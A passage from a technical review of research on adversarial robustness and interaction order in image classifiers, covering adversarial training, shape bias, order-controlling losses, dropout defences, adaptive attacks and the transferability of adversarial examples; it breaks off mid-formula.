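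Ren and colleagues propose instead that the features adversarial training adds are low-order interactions, usually local shapes, and do not model the global shape of the foreground object. Their measurements can't establish that these shapes are local, because context order doesn't depend on distance.

More recent tests support the negative half of the revision. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, generated pairs of pictures from the same sixteen square pieces, which might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A model gets credit only if it recognises both, so local texture is not enough. Training convolutional networks against stronger adversarial attacks increased their preference for shape on the usual benchmark but had no effect on this score. The best of the 86 models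 were vision transformers trained either without labels or with text. When Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one of these transformers to nearby patches, its score fell sharply.

The usual benchmark may also have exaggerated the shift toward shape. Its images combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, and its score is the share of correct answers that follow the shape. A model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures therefore scores the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a new benchmark with cleaner images of each cue and measured how highly the model ranked the correct class among all classes. They compared twelve adversarially trained ResNet-50s with a standard one. The old benchmark showed a large shift toward shape, but the new one showed no significant change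 in preference (p = 0.489), and the adversarially trained networks were no better at using either cue.

This result is not fully independent, because Kim and colleagues assumed in advance that adversarial training would favour neither cue and counted agreement with that assumption as evidence for their benchmark. The anagram test did not rely on this assumption, and its results support the same conclusion.

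The shuffling results can be compatible with both. A network that relies on contours spanning a quarter of the image will lose accuracy when shuffling cuts those contours, even if its output depends little on how the large parts fit together. Adversarial training may thus favour structure larger than texture and smaller than the whole object. None of these tests measures interactions, so they don't show whether the features are low-order.

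*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) describes the features inside robust networks as simpler and more generic than those in standard networks. Their simplicity fits the low-order account, but their generality fits poorly with the claim that adversarially trained networks acquire category-specific features. The paper examines internal features, while that claim is based on joint effects on the output, so the two don't directly contradict each other.

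### What else differs between the networks

Ren and colleagues found that robustness and a different pattern of interactions occur together. Adversarial training also changes much else in a network, so their comparison cannot establish that the interactions cause the robustness.

Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate than standard ones on clean images. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and Zhu report 94.5% for a standard ResNet-18 and 86.3% for one trained against PGD with an ε of 8/255. To control for this difference, they also tested an underfitted network trained on clean images, with an accuracy of 86.8%. It had no resistance to attack, and a similar control did no better than the standard network on the Tiny ImageNet photographs with altered textures. Poor fit alone therefore explains neither the robustness nor the reduced reliance on texture.

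Ren and colleagues have no such control for interactions. A network with lower accuracy tends to give the correct class a lower probability, and the curvature of the log-probability depends on that probability. Lower accuracy could therefore change both ΔI and D⁽ᵐ⁾ even if the network combines patches in the same way. Measuring an underfitted network and a series of networks trained against increasingly strong attacks would show whether the interaction pattern follows robustness or accuracy.

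Another candidate is the number of features a network stores. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by letting features share directions, which is called superposition, but the features then interfere with each other. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained toy networks to compress 100 inputs into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. Thirty inputs had large values and seventy had small ones. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the seventy small inputs at all four sparsity levels tested, whereas networks with standard training dropped none of them at two of those levels.

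The set-up makes this outcome likely, because the attack could move the input by roughly 0.9 to 1.4, while a weak input never exceeded 0.2. Still, the idea suggests that higher disentanglement, as measured by D⁽ᵐ⁾, could be a by-product of storing fewer features. With less interference, the effect of two patches should depend less on what else is visible, so the signs of Δv should agree more often.

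*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023), from the same group, compared Harsanyi dividends in pairs of VGG networks trained to recognise the handwritten digit 3. Between two normally trained VGG-13s, 61% of the sizeable dividends in one network were also sizeable in the other, compared with 66% between two adversarially trained ones. The gap mostly disappeared when the comparison included only the largest dividends, and each figure comes from a single pair of networks. The paper measured how attacks disturb the dividends of sets of different sizes only in a normally trained VGG-16, so its results don't show whether adversarial training protects the dividends of large sets.

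### Transformers

The ImageNet networks that Ren and colleagues compared are all convolutional, so evidence from transformers is valuable. The available evidence concerns attention, the weights that determine how much each patch draws on every other patch. In *PatchGuard* (2025), a study of transformers that detect anomalies in images, the adversarially trained model spread its attention over more patches than the normally trained one. When the researchers grouped brain scans by how widely the last layer spread its attention, attacks on both models did less damage in the groups with wider attention. *PatchGuard* also gives a theoretical argument that narrowly focused attention is easier to attack.

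This fits badly with the idea that robust networks rely on local features. But it does not refute the claim about low-order interactions, because a model can use many patches and still have zero interaction at every order if it only adds up their separate contributions.

In models that process images and text, by contrast, *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) found that after adversarial fine-tuning, attention in the first block hardly varied with the input (similarities of 0.98 or more) and concentrated on bright or blank areas of the background. The paper argues that the models gain robustness by replacing vulnerable low-level features with this fixed response. If so, part of the robustness comes from ignoring some of the input before the model combines many patches.

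Fine-tuning can also make a transformer more robust to altered images without changing its features much. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, 2026) fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on blurred photographs and raised its accuracy on new blurred ones from 65% to as much as 75%. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into a large set of rarely active features, to compare the model's responses to clean and blurred images. The similarity between the two responses had almost the same distribution before and after fine-tuning. Despite the title, the study used blur and random noise rather than adversarial attacks, and gains on one did not carry over to the other. The result is therefore little evidence about adversarial robustness, and the context-order measurements still need to be repeated on an adversarially trained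 transformer.

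## Experiments that change interaction order

Changing the interaction order and measuring the effect on robustness is a more direct test than comparing standard and adversarially trained networks, which does not isolate the effect of order. Deng and colleagues changed the order during training, using extra losses that make a network favour low, middle or high orders. Ren and colleagues had earlier tried a cruder method, deleting pixels from finished adversarial examples on the theory that this removes high-order interactions.

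### Strong ends and a weak middle

Deng and colleagues first measured which orders ordinary networks use. At each order, they averaged the size of I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) over pairs and inputs, then divided by the mean over all orders, so every network's curve averages 1. In networks for images, text, point clouds and tabular data, the curve was usually high at orders below 0.1n and above 0.9n, and lowest near 0.5n. This U shape appeared within the first ten passes through the training data and then hardly changed.

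Their explanation is about the number of contexts. For a given pair, I⁽ᵐ⁾ is an average over all C(n − 2, m) sets of m other regions. There is only one such set at order 0 and one at order n − 2, but with just ten inputs there are already 70 at order 4. Each context contributes its own gradient when training adjusts the network's parameters. If these gradients are independent and average to zero, they largely cancel, and what remains shrinks with the square root of the number of contexts. Multiplying by the order's weight in the decomposition of the output gives the strength with which training acts on order m:

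F⁽ᵐ⁾ ∝ (n − 1 − m) / √C(n − 2, m).

With 256 patches, this formula is far too extreme. There are about 2 × 10²¹ contexts at order 13 (0.05n), so the predicted strength there is about fifty billion times smaller than at order 0, but real networks still have strong interactions at that order. Deng and colleagues get a close match by replacing n with a much smaller number, arguing that a network's features are highly redundant. The match is less impressive because this number can be chosen so freely. The formula also accounts for the weak middle orders better than for the strong high orders, since with n = 10 it falls from 1 at order 0 to 0.06 near the middle and recovers to only 0.11 at the highest order.

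Some of the U shape may come from how strength is measured. The strength at order m is the size of an average over contexts, so interactions of opposite sign can cancel at every order except the lowest and highest, which have only one context each. Low strength at middle orders could therefore mean that interactions there change sign between contexts, rather than that the network failed to learn them.

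For the robustness question, the useful part of the finding is that ordinary networks have plenty of high-order interactions to suppress.

### Losses that favour chosen orders

Both of the extra losses use the difference in output between a smaller and a larger set of visible regions. Take a random set S₂ containing a fraction r₂ of the regions, and a random set S₁ inside it containing a fraction r₁ of them. Then

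Δu(r₁, r₂) = the average of v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) · v(S₁).

The factor r₂/r₁ cancels the contributions that regions make individually. Suppose there are four regions, the score with everything masked is 0, and each visible region adds 1. The score is 2 with two regions visible and 4 with all four, so Δu(0.5, 1) = 4 − 2 × 2 = 0. If the score is instead 4 when all four are visible and 0 otherwise, Δu(0.5, 1) = 4 − 2 × 0 = 4.

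Deng and colleagues proved in 2021 that Δu is a weighted sum of interactions plus a constant. The weight rises linearly from order 0 to about r₁n, then falls to zero at about r₂n. Δu(0.3, 0.7) thus contains every order up to 0.7n, with the most weight near 0.3n. In their experiments, though, the losses mostly changed the orders between r₁n and r₂n.

The loss that encourages a range of orders treats the Δu values for the classes as logits and applies the usual classification loss to the resulting prediction. The loss that suppresses a range is lowest when that prediction is spread evenly over the classes. Each is added to the ordinary classification loss, so the network still has to classify the full input correctly.

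The formula breaks down when r₁ is 0, so the experiments use v(S₂) − v(∅) in that case, which still includes the contributions of single regions. This simplifies two of the settings. Encouraging orders from 0 to 0.5n means training the network to classify correctly while a random half of the input is masked, which is close to ordinary dropout on the inputs. Suppressing the same orders means training it to favor no class when it receives only a random half of the input.

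The losses changed the curves as intended. For example, encouraging both orders 0.2n–0.4n and orders 0.6n–0.8n in an AlexNet produced a curve with two peaks. But each curve is scaled to average 1, so it shows only how a network divides its interactions among the orders. If all of a network's interactions shrank by half, its curve would stay the same.

### Robustness of the resulting networks

Deng and colleagues tested the robustness of multilayer perceptrons (fully connected networks) with five or eight layers on two tabular datasets. On Census, the networks used 12 variables to predict whether a person's income was above a threshold. On Commercial, they used 10 variables to predict whether a piece of television footage was an advertisement. The attack was untargeted PGD with a step size of 0.01. It ran for 100 steps with ε = 0.6 on Census and for 50 steps with ε = 0.2 on Commercial. The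 table gives the percentage of inputs each network classified correctly under attack.

| Network | Census, 5 layers | Census, 8 layers | Commercial, 5 layers | Commercial, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 42.40 | 44.65 | 29.76 | 28.86 |
| Normal | 38.22 | 39.33 | 27.01 | 25.92 |
| Middle-order | 15.93 | 18.10 | 23.70 | 22.55 |
| High-order | 7.31 | 2.02 | 22.00 | 20.58 |

Low-order networks beat normal ones in all four columns, by about 3 to 5 points. High-order networks did worse than normal ones in all four, by 31 and 37 points on Census and by about 5 on Commercial. Deng and colleagues conclude that low-order interactions support robustness and that vulnerability comes mainly from high-order ones.

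The middle-order networks don't fit the second half of that conclusion. Their interactions are concentrated in the middle orders, so the low and high orders together have a smaller share than in a normal network. If high-order interactions were the main source of vulnerability, moving interactions away from the high orders should have improved robustness, or at least done little harm. But the middle-order networks were less robust than normal ones every time, and on Census they lost more than 20 points.

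The losses suggest another explanation. The 2021 paper by Deng and colleagues, which already reports all sixteen figures, gives the settings. For the high-order networks, they encouraged orders from 0.6n to n and suppressed those from 0 to 0.5n. With these settings, the encouraging loss falls when the correct class has a high logit on the full input and a low logit when 40% of the variables are set to their average values. This trains the network to lower the correct class's logit when some of its inputs change. An attacker who can move every variable by up to ε can imitate part of that change.

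The middle-order loss has the same effect, since it falls when the correct class's logit is low with 30% of the variables visible and high with 70% visible. The low-order networks instead learned to classify inputs correctly with half of the variables masked. The ranking might therefore come entirely from how sensitive each kind of training makes a network to changes in its inputs, since robustness is very nearly the same thing as low sensitivity to such changes. Neither paper reports the size of each network's input gradients, which would help show how much of the difference this explains.

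Deng and colleagues also used different loss weights, 10 for the low- and middle-order networks and 1 for the high-order ones, so the comparison does not vary order alone. They report one accuracy for each network and don't indicate how much it would vary if they trained the network again, so a gain of 3 points could be due to variation between training runs.

Even the low-order networks are not robust in any practical sense. Every network in the table scores below 50%. Both tasks have two classes, so a rule that always gives the more common answer is right at least half the time, and no attack can affect it because it ignores the input.

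The result is also hard to extend to images. With 12 variables, an interaction at order 0.6n has about seven other variables in its context, and a joint effect of the whole input involves only 12, whereas the measurements on photographs used 256 patches. Deng and colleagues also trained low- and high-order image networks but did not report attacking them.

### Compared with adversarial training

Adversarial training is a useful benchmark here. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under attack. As of April 2026, its top entry for CIFAR-10 classified 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of attacked ones correctly, with perturbations limited to an ε of 8/255. Ordinary networks classify almost no attacked images correctly at that limit. The top model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer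 and colleagues, 2024), was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. But progress has been slow even with such efforts. According to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, the best accuracy under attack rose from 44% with the original method of Mądry and colleagues to 71% about six years later.

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the data, networks and attacks all differ. Deng and colleagues did not include an adversarially trained perceptron on Census and Commercial, which would be the right comparison. Still, a gain of 3 to 5 points is much smaller than what adversarial training achieves on images, so a shift toward low orders, at least one produced by these losses, is unlikely to be the main reason adversarial training works. Deng and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the order of interactions "does not fully determine" robustness, since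 adversarially trained networks also have interactions that are more resistant to attack.

Deng and colleagues also evaluated the perceptrons with a weaker test than the leaderboard's, using only PGD. The leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a set of attacks that includes some that use gradients and some that do not. *RobustBench* (2021), which introduced the leaderboard, cites a large study in which almost every defence tested with AutoAttack proved less robust than originally reported. The high-order networks' scores on Census had already collapsed under PGD, and a stronger attack could only lower them further, but it might also remove the low-order networks' small advantage.

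### What low-order networks give up

Low-order networks fit their training data less closely. The next table gives Deng and colleagues' results for VGG-16. The gap is the difference between test loss and training loss.

| Network | CIFAR-10, training loss | CIFAR-10, gap | Tiny ImageNet, training loss | Tiny ImageNet, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 0.059 | 0.396 | 0.226 | 1.75 |
| Normal | 0.002 | 0.507 | 0.006 | 2.98 |
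| High-order | 0.002 | 0.614 | 0.011 | 3.35 |

Deng and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which low orders help generalization and high orders help fitting. The claim about fitting is doubtful, since high-order networks fitted the training data no better than normal ones, and slightly worse on Tiny ImageNet. The claim about generalization has clearer support, because the test loss (the sum of the two columns) is lowest for the low-order network on both datasets. AlexNet shows the same pattern.

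Accuracy hardly changed in the 2021 experiments. Low-order networks were 0.5 to 1.6 points less accurate than normal ones on clean CIFAR-10 images. On Tiny ImageNet, two of the three low-order networks were about 2.5 points more accurate, and the other was half a point less accurate. A lower test loss with similar accuracy usually means that a network is less confident when it is wrong, which many other regularization methods also achieve. The poorer fit therefore matters little in practice. The added computing time matters more, since training with either loss took two to three times as long.

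The other reported drawback of low-order networks is that they make less use of global structure. Deng and colleagues masked increasing portions of each test image, either by removing random patches, which breaks up the object, or by removing patches around the edge, which leaves the middle whole. High-order networks were much more accurate when the middle was whole. Low-order networks did about equally well with both kinds of masking, and sometimes better when random patches were removed. Deng and colleagues conclude that high-order networks represent the overall structure of an object and that low-order ones behave more like a bag of local features.

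This test is flawed because the losses also use random masking. These high-order networks were trained by suppressing orders 0 to 0.5n, which teaches them to have no preference between classes when a random half of the patches is missing, so their low accuracy on such images is a direct result of the training. The low-order networks were also trained on randomly masked images, since suppressing orders 0.7n to n pushes a network's preferences between classes on a 70% visible image toward 70% of their full strength. A fairer test would damage the structure in a way the losses did not use, such as shuffling the patches.

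### Removing high orders from a finished attack

Ren and colleagues altered the attacked images instead of the networks. They took ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and ran PGD on each until the network misclassified it. They then applied a form of input dropout, replacing a random 10%, 20% or 30% of the pixels with the average of the surrounding ones, and counted how often the network classified the images correctly again.

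Their case that this removes high-order interactions rests on a short derivation. Suppose dropout masks a fraction α of n regions at random and leaves k = (1 − α)n. The decomposition of the output applies to the k that are left, and averaging over all the ways to choose them gives

new weight of order m = (k − 1 − m) / (n(n − 1)), for m up to k − 2.

Dropout eliminates the highest orders because too few regions remain to form their contexts. The remaining orders all lose the same amount of weight, α/(n − 1). Low orders start with more weight, so they lose a smaller share, roughly α/(1 − m/n). With α = 0.3, the loss is 30% at order 0, 60% at order 0.5n and 100% above about 0.7n. Ren and colleagues say that dropout affects low orders only slightly, which understates a loss of 30% or more.

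The effect is easier to see with Harsanyi dividends, because a set's dividend remains only if dropout keeps every member of the set. At α = 0.3, on average about 70% of a single region's effect remains, 49% of a pair's, and 3% of the effect of a set of ten. Dropout therefore removes much more of the joint effects of large sets than of small ones, but a set can be far smaller than the image and still lose nearly all of its effect.

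For comparison, Ren and colleagues used cutout, which Terrance DeVries and Graham Taylor proposed in 2017 as a training method. It masks one square of the image, here a quarter of the area. The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples that each method corrected.

| Network | Cutout (25%) | Dropout 10% | Dropout 20% | Dropout 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 7.12 | 19.62 | 35.55 | 44.14 |
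| ResNet-50, standard | 10.63 | 28.53 | 45.53 | 52.33 |
| DenseNet-161, standard | 11.32 | 27.16 | 46.15 | 56.35 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 23.92 | 22.46 | 33.78 | 39.18 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 24.27 | 23.23 | 35.23 | 41.54 |
| DenseNet-161, adversarially trained | 35.65 | 24.65 | 39.25 | 45.74 |

Ren and colleagues treat cutout as a rough version of dropout and conclude that removing high-order interactions is the more essential defence, which is hard to accept given their own derivation. In that derivation, the interaction orders removed depend only on how many pixels are left, so cutout at 25% should remove about as much as dropout at 20% to 30%. But on the standard ResNet-18, dropout in that range corrected five to six times as many examples as cutout did.

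The difference more likely comes from how each kind of masking changes the image. Filling in scattered pixels from their neighbours smooths away part of the perturbation and leaves the photograph almost as recognisable as before, while a blank square can hide the object. Filling from neighbours also violates the derivation's assumption that a masked pixel holds a fixed baseline value with no information about the image.

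Attacks on adversarially trained networks act more through low-order interactions than attacks on standard networks do, so removing high-order interactions should correct fewer adversarial examples. The results with 30% dropout fit this prediction, with a correction rate 5 to 11 points lower on the adversarially trained networks. But cutout corrected more than twice as many examples on the adversarially trained networks as on the standard ones, which contradicts the prediction if cutout also works by removing high-order interactions.

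The attack was also easy to undo because it stopped at the first wrong answer, which left each image only just across the boundary between two classes. Dropping 30% of the pixels removes most of the perturbation at those pixels, and that alone might return many images to the correct class, whatever happens to the interactions. One useful control would be to restore 30% of the pixels to their original values, which weakens the perturbation without removing any of the picture. Another would be to add random noise that changes the image as much as dropout does, which would show how many examples an arbitrary change of that size corrects.

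### Attackers who know about the defence

A more basic weakness of the experiment as a test of a defence is that the attacker worked on the undefended network and did not know that dropout would follow. A real attacker might know about the dropout and could then make a perturbation that survives it. At each step of PGD, the attacker would apply many random dropouts to the current image, compute the gradient for each, and move in the average direction. An attack adjusted to a particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

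Li and colleagues' patch-dropping control succeeded in transfer tests, which suggests that this would work, because a perturbation whose parts can succeed separately should lose less of its effect when pixels are deleted.

Adaptive attacks became a standard requirement after Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* in 2018. They studied defences that make gradients uninformative, for example by adding randomness or a step with no useful derivative. Gradient attacks then fail to find adversarial examples that still exist. Random dropout at test time adds this kind of randomness.

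Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. The second entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list adds MeanSparse, an operation that makes features sparser, to an adversarially trained network. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack that used a substitute gradient for the added operation lowered the score to 73.10%. The network without the operation scores very close to that, so most of the apparent gain arose because AutoAttack did not suit the defence. The difference between low-order and normal perceptrons is of a similar size, 3 to 5 points, and was measured with only one attack.

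## Other explanations of adversarial examples and transfer

Experiments that change interaction order also change other things, such as how sensitive a network is to small changes. The case for interactions therefore depends partly on whether they explain anything that other accounts don't. The main alternative explanations of adversarial examples are fine detail in the image, faint but predictive patterns in the data, the shape of the loss, and features that share directions inside the network.

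### Fine detail in the image

Adversarial perturbations often look like noise, which suggests that networks are vulnerable to changes in detail that people barely notice. Researchers commonly make this precise in two ways. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, and high-frequency waves carry the rapid changes from pixel to pixel. A singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple patterns, each a column of values multiplied by a row of values, and the image's rank is the number of patterns needed. Several groups found that adversarial training makes networks use lower frequencies, and Malhar Jere and colleagues found in 2020 that it makes them rely more on low-rank patterns.

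Ren and colleagues compared frequency with interaction using Fisher's discriminant ratio, which divides the variance between two groups by the variance within them. High-order interactions separated clean images from attacked ones better than the strength of any frequency did. They conclude that interactions capture a more essential property of adversarial perturbations.

The comparison favors interactions, though. Computing an interaction requires the network and the correct class, whose score the attack was designed to lower, while the frequency measure uses only the pixels. The log-probability of the correct class would also separate the groups very well, but it wouldn't explain adversarial examples. Photographs also differ a lot in how much fine detail they contain, which raises the variance within each group and lowers the ratio for frequency, even if the perturbation itself is almost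 entirely high-frequency.

A fairer comparison could start from a detector that Puyudi Yang and colleagues proposed in 2019. It masks one region of the input at a time and records how far the score of the predicted class falls, so it doesn't need the correct label. Ren and colleagues proved that this fall equals the region's contribution on its own plus its average interaction with other regions, summed over all orders with equal weight. The highest orders count as much as any other, whereas the decomposition of the output gives them very little weight. But the detector adds all the orders together, so its success is not evidence for high orders in particular.

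To test rank, Ren and colleagues reduced clean and attacked images to a quarter of their full rank and then to a sixteenth. The first reduction raised high-order interactions much more in attacked images than in clean ones, while low-order interactions responded similarly in both. Ren and colleagues again conclude that interaction is the more basic property.

A simpler explanation is that reducing the rank weakens the attack. Most of a photograph's content lies in its first few patterns, while noise spreads over nearly all of them, so the reduction removes a larger share of the perturbation than of the picture. The attack had reduced high-order interactions, and they rise again as it weakens, which both accounts predict.

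The high-frequency and high-order explanations predict different results for an attack confined to low frequencies. The attack should mostly fail if high frequencies are essential, but it can succeed if high-order interactions are essential, and at equal strength it should then disturb those interactions as much as an ordinary attack does. Ren and colleagues did not run this test.

### Faint patterns that predict the class

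Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that perturbations alter patterns that are useful for classification. On this view, a photograph of a dog contains patterns that people don't notice but that reliably predict "dog", even in new photographs. Networks learn these patterns because doing so improves accuracy, and attackers can reverse the patterns because they are faint. Networks trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them to fool one network tends to fool others, which explains transfer without involving interactions.

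The best evidence comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who perturbed training images toward a wrong class, labeled each image with that class, and trained a new network on these images. The labels look wrong to a person, but the new network still learned to classify clean images correctly, as Gorton and Lewis (2025) recount in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. The perturbations must therefore have contained something that also predicts the class in ordinary photographs.

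The two accounts overlap if the faint patterns span many patches, because reversing them would then change high-order interactions. They lead to different predictions for a network that scores each patch separately and adds up the scores, because its logits have no interactions between patches. An attacker can still reverse faint predictive patterns if each patch contains them, and the perturbation can still transfer. But this network should be unusually hard to attack if vulnerability comes mainly from high-order interactions.

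The wrong-label experiment could also test the claim about transfer. If penalising interaction makes a perturbation rely more on patterns that networks share, a network trained on wrongly labelled images from a penalised attack should classify clean images better than one trained on such images from an ordinary attack of the same size.

### Slightly robust source models

Shared patterns may also explain why some source models are better than others. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used ResNet-50s adversarially trained with different L2 limits to perturb 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with an L-infinity limit of 16/255 on each perturbation. Each attack aimed at one randomly chosen wrong class and succeeded only if the target model predicted that class. The table gives the success rates for their best loss function.

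| Target model | Ordinary source | Source trained with limit 0.1 | Source trained with limit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT (transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP (transformer trained with text) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Adversarial training of the source with a limit of 0.1 nearly doubled success against VGG-16, although the perturbations in the attack can be more than 200 times as long as that limit. Stronger training helped less against convolutional targets. Springer and colleagues suggest that slightly robust networks rely on patterns that overlap with those of every ordinary network tested, while very robust networks don't use many of the faint patterns that ordinary networks use. Consistent with this, success against adversarially trained targets kept rising as the source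 became more robust.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the same peak by two properties of the source model: its smoothness and the similarity of its gradient to the target's. They measure smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the pixels, averaged over clean images. A smaller eigenvalue means a smoother model, whose gradient changes less as the image changes. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. They adapt a theorem that gives a lower bound on the probability of transfer, and the bound rises with both smoothness and similarity.

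Adversarial training affects smoothness and gradient similarity differently. Near a minimum of the loss, the gradient is close to zero, so the worst perturbation of length ε raises the loss by about ½σε², where σ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input. Training against such perturbations therefore penalises curvature. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, σ dropped steeply at first as ε increased and then levelled off, while gradient similarity declined gradually. Transfer improves while smoothness is increasing quickly, then worsens once smoothness levels off and similarity keeps declining.

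This peak is hard to explain by interaction alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that perturbations made on adversarially trained sources have lower total interaction. If interaction keeps falling as training gets stronger, their account predicts that transfer will keep improving, but past the peak it gets worse against ordinary convolutional targets. The explanation would then also have to involve the match between source and target. But neither Springer and colleagues nor Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured interactions, so interaction may stop falling at the peak.

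### When smoothness does not help

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also compared source models trained in other ways. Input-gradient regularization penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and Jacobian regularization penalises the gradients of the logits. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for parameters that can change slightly without raising the training loss much. Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct class slightly less than full probability and to divide the rest evenly among the other classes. Every source model below was smoother than one with standard training. The figures are success rates against VGG-16 with perturbations limited to 8/255, counting any wrong answer as a success.

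| Training of the source | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.4% | 28.7% |
| Label smoothing (weakest setting) | 44.8% | 13.2% |
| Adversarial training | 82.7% | 52.1% |
| Input-gradient regularization | 93.2% | 62.5% |
| Jacobian regularization | 91.3% | 68.5% |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 94.1% | 58.7% |
| Sharpness-aware minimization and Jacobian regularization | 96.6% | 76.6% |

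Smoothness alone does not correctly rank source models by how well their adversarial examples transfer. Input-gradient regularization made networks smoother than sharpness-aware minimization did, but examples from networks trained with sharpness-aware minimization transferred better in 23 of 24 comparisons on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, they transferred worse in 21 of 24. Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute the success of sharpness-aware minimization to gradients that align unusually well with those of other networks. Combining it with Jacobian regularization worked best in most comparisons.

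The result for label smoothing matters more for the interaction account. Zhang, Wang and colleagues hold that a source model that spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes produces perturbations that interact less and transfer better. Label smoothing trains a network to do almost exactly that, yet it cut the success rate by more than a third on CIFAR-10 and by more than half on ImageNette. They can reply that they expect balance to help only among classes that resemble the correct one. That would make their account consistent with the result but harder to test, because it leaves open how much balance is too much. Zhang, Hu and colleagues can explain the drop more directly, since label smoothing also sharply reduced gradient similarity.

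### Flat regions around the adversarial example

Related work examines the loss around the finished adversarial example instead of the clean image. *LGV* (2022) hypothesized that wide maxima of the source's loss transfer better than sharp ones. The usual intuition is that the target's loss is a slightly shifted version of the source's, and a small shift matters less at a wide maximum than at a sharp one. *LGV* also notes that flatness alone can't be enough, because a loss with no gradient would be perfectly flat but give the attacker no direction to follow.

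*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) reported that seeking flat regions improved transfer but acknowledged that the link had not yet been analyzed theoretically. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) compared attack methods on an Inception-v3 source. Transfer had a correlation of −1 with the spread of loss values around the adversarial example and −0.87 with the slope there. Each data point is a whole attack method, so there are only a handful of points, and a perfect correlation is much easier to get with so few.

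*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) bounds how badly an adversarial example can do on target models. The bound depends on how well the example does on the source models, how sharp the source loss is around it, and how much the source and target models disagree, plus terms for sampling error and the size of the region considered. A measure of interaction on the source could replace the sharpness term, but it would not capture disagreement between models, which the evidence on slightly robust sources suggests matters a great deal.

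### Is average interaction just curvature?

In the quadratic model behind the transfer proofs, total interaction equals the curvature of the loss along the perturbation times the perturbation's squared length. In real networks, whose losses are not quadratic, the two still differ surprisingly little when interaction is averaged over all orders.

The shortcut behind the interaction loss takes what each unit adds when the rest of the perturbation is in place and subtracts what it adds to the clean image. Summing over the units gives the total interaction between different units. If v is the loss, the units are small and the loss is smooth, each of these contributions is close to a slope of the loss multiplied by the size of the unit. Adding them up gives approximately

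δ · [ ∇L(x + δ) − ∇L(x) ],

which is how much the slope along the perturbation changes between the clean image and the attacked one. This is exactly the average curvature along the straight line between the two images, times the squared length of the perturbation. The derivation doesn't require the loss to be quadratic.

The approximation leaves out curvature inside each unit. The omitted curvature may be small when the units are single pixels, but it could be substantial with a 16 × 16 grid, because each cell of a standard ImageNet photograph then contains 196 pixels, and neighbouring pixels probably affect each other most.

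The finding that less interaction goes with better transfer is therefore largely about curvature. This helps to explain why penalising interaction, averaging gradients and searching for flat regions all improve transfer. Sorting interactions by order adds less than it might seem to, because an order-m interaction roughly tracks curvature at the point where a share m/n of the perturbation is in place. Curvature along the line does not capture which units affect each other or whether they lie close together.

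None of this applies to the claim about image regions, because masking moves a photograph far from the line between the clean and attacked images. Ren and colleagues' measurements could be informative even if curvature fully explains the transfer result.

### Features that share directions

The newest alternative explanation attributes adversarial examples to interference from superposition, in which activating one feature also slightly activates others whose directions overlap with its own. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many features so that their interference adds up. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that a small network's vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed.

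An example with three classes in two dimensions shows how this works. Suppose the class directions are v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (−0.7, 0.7), and the input contains evidence of 1, 0.8 and 0 for the three classes. The network adds the directions in proportion to the evidence, which gives (1, 0.8), and scores each class by the dot product of this sum with the class's direction. Class 1 wins with a score of 1, against 0.8 for class 2. If an attacker adds 0.2 of evidence for class 3, the sum becomes (0.86, 0.94) and class 2 wins, even though the evidence for classes 1 and 2 is unchanged and class 1 still has the most.

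Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested networks of this kind. Each had two linear layers and had to say which class had the most evidence in the input. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed while the true answer stayed the same. In the linear case the best perturbation for turning class j into class k is proportional to

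Wᵀ(w_k − w_j),

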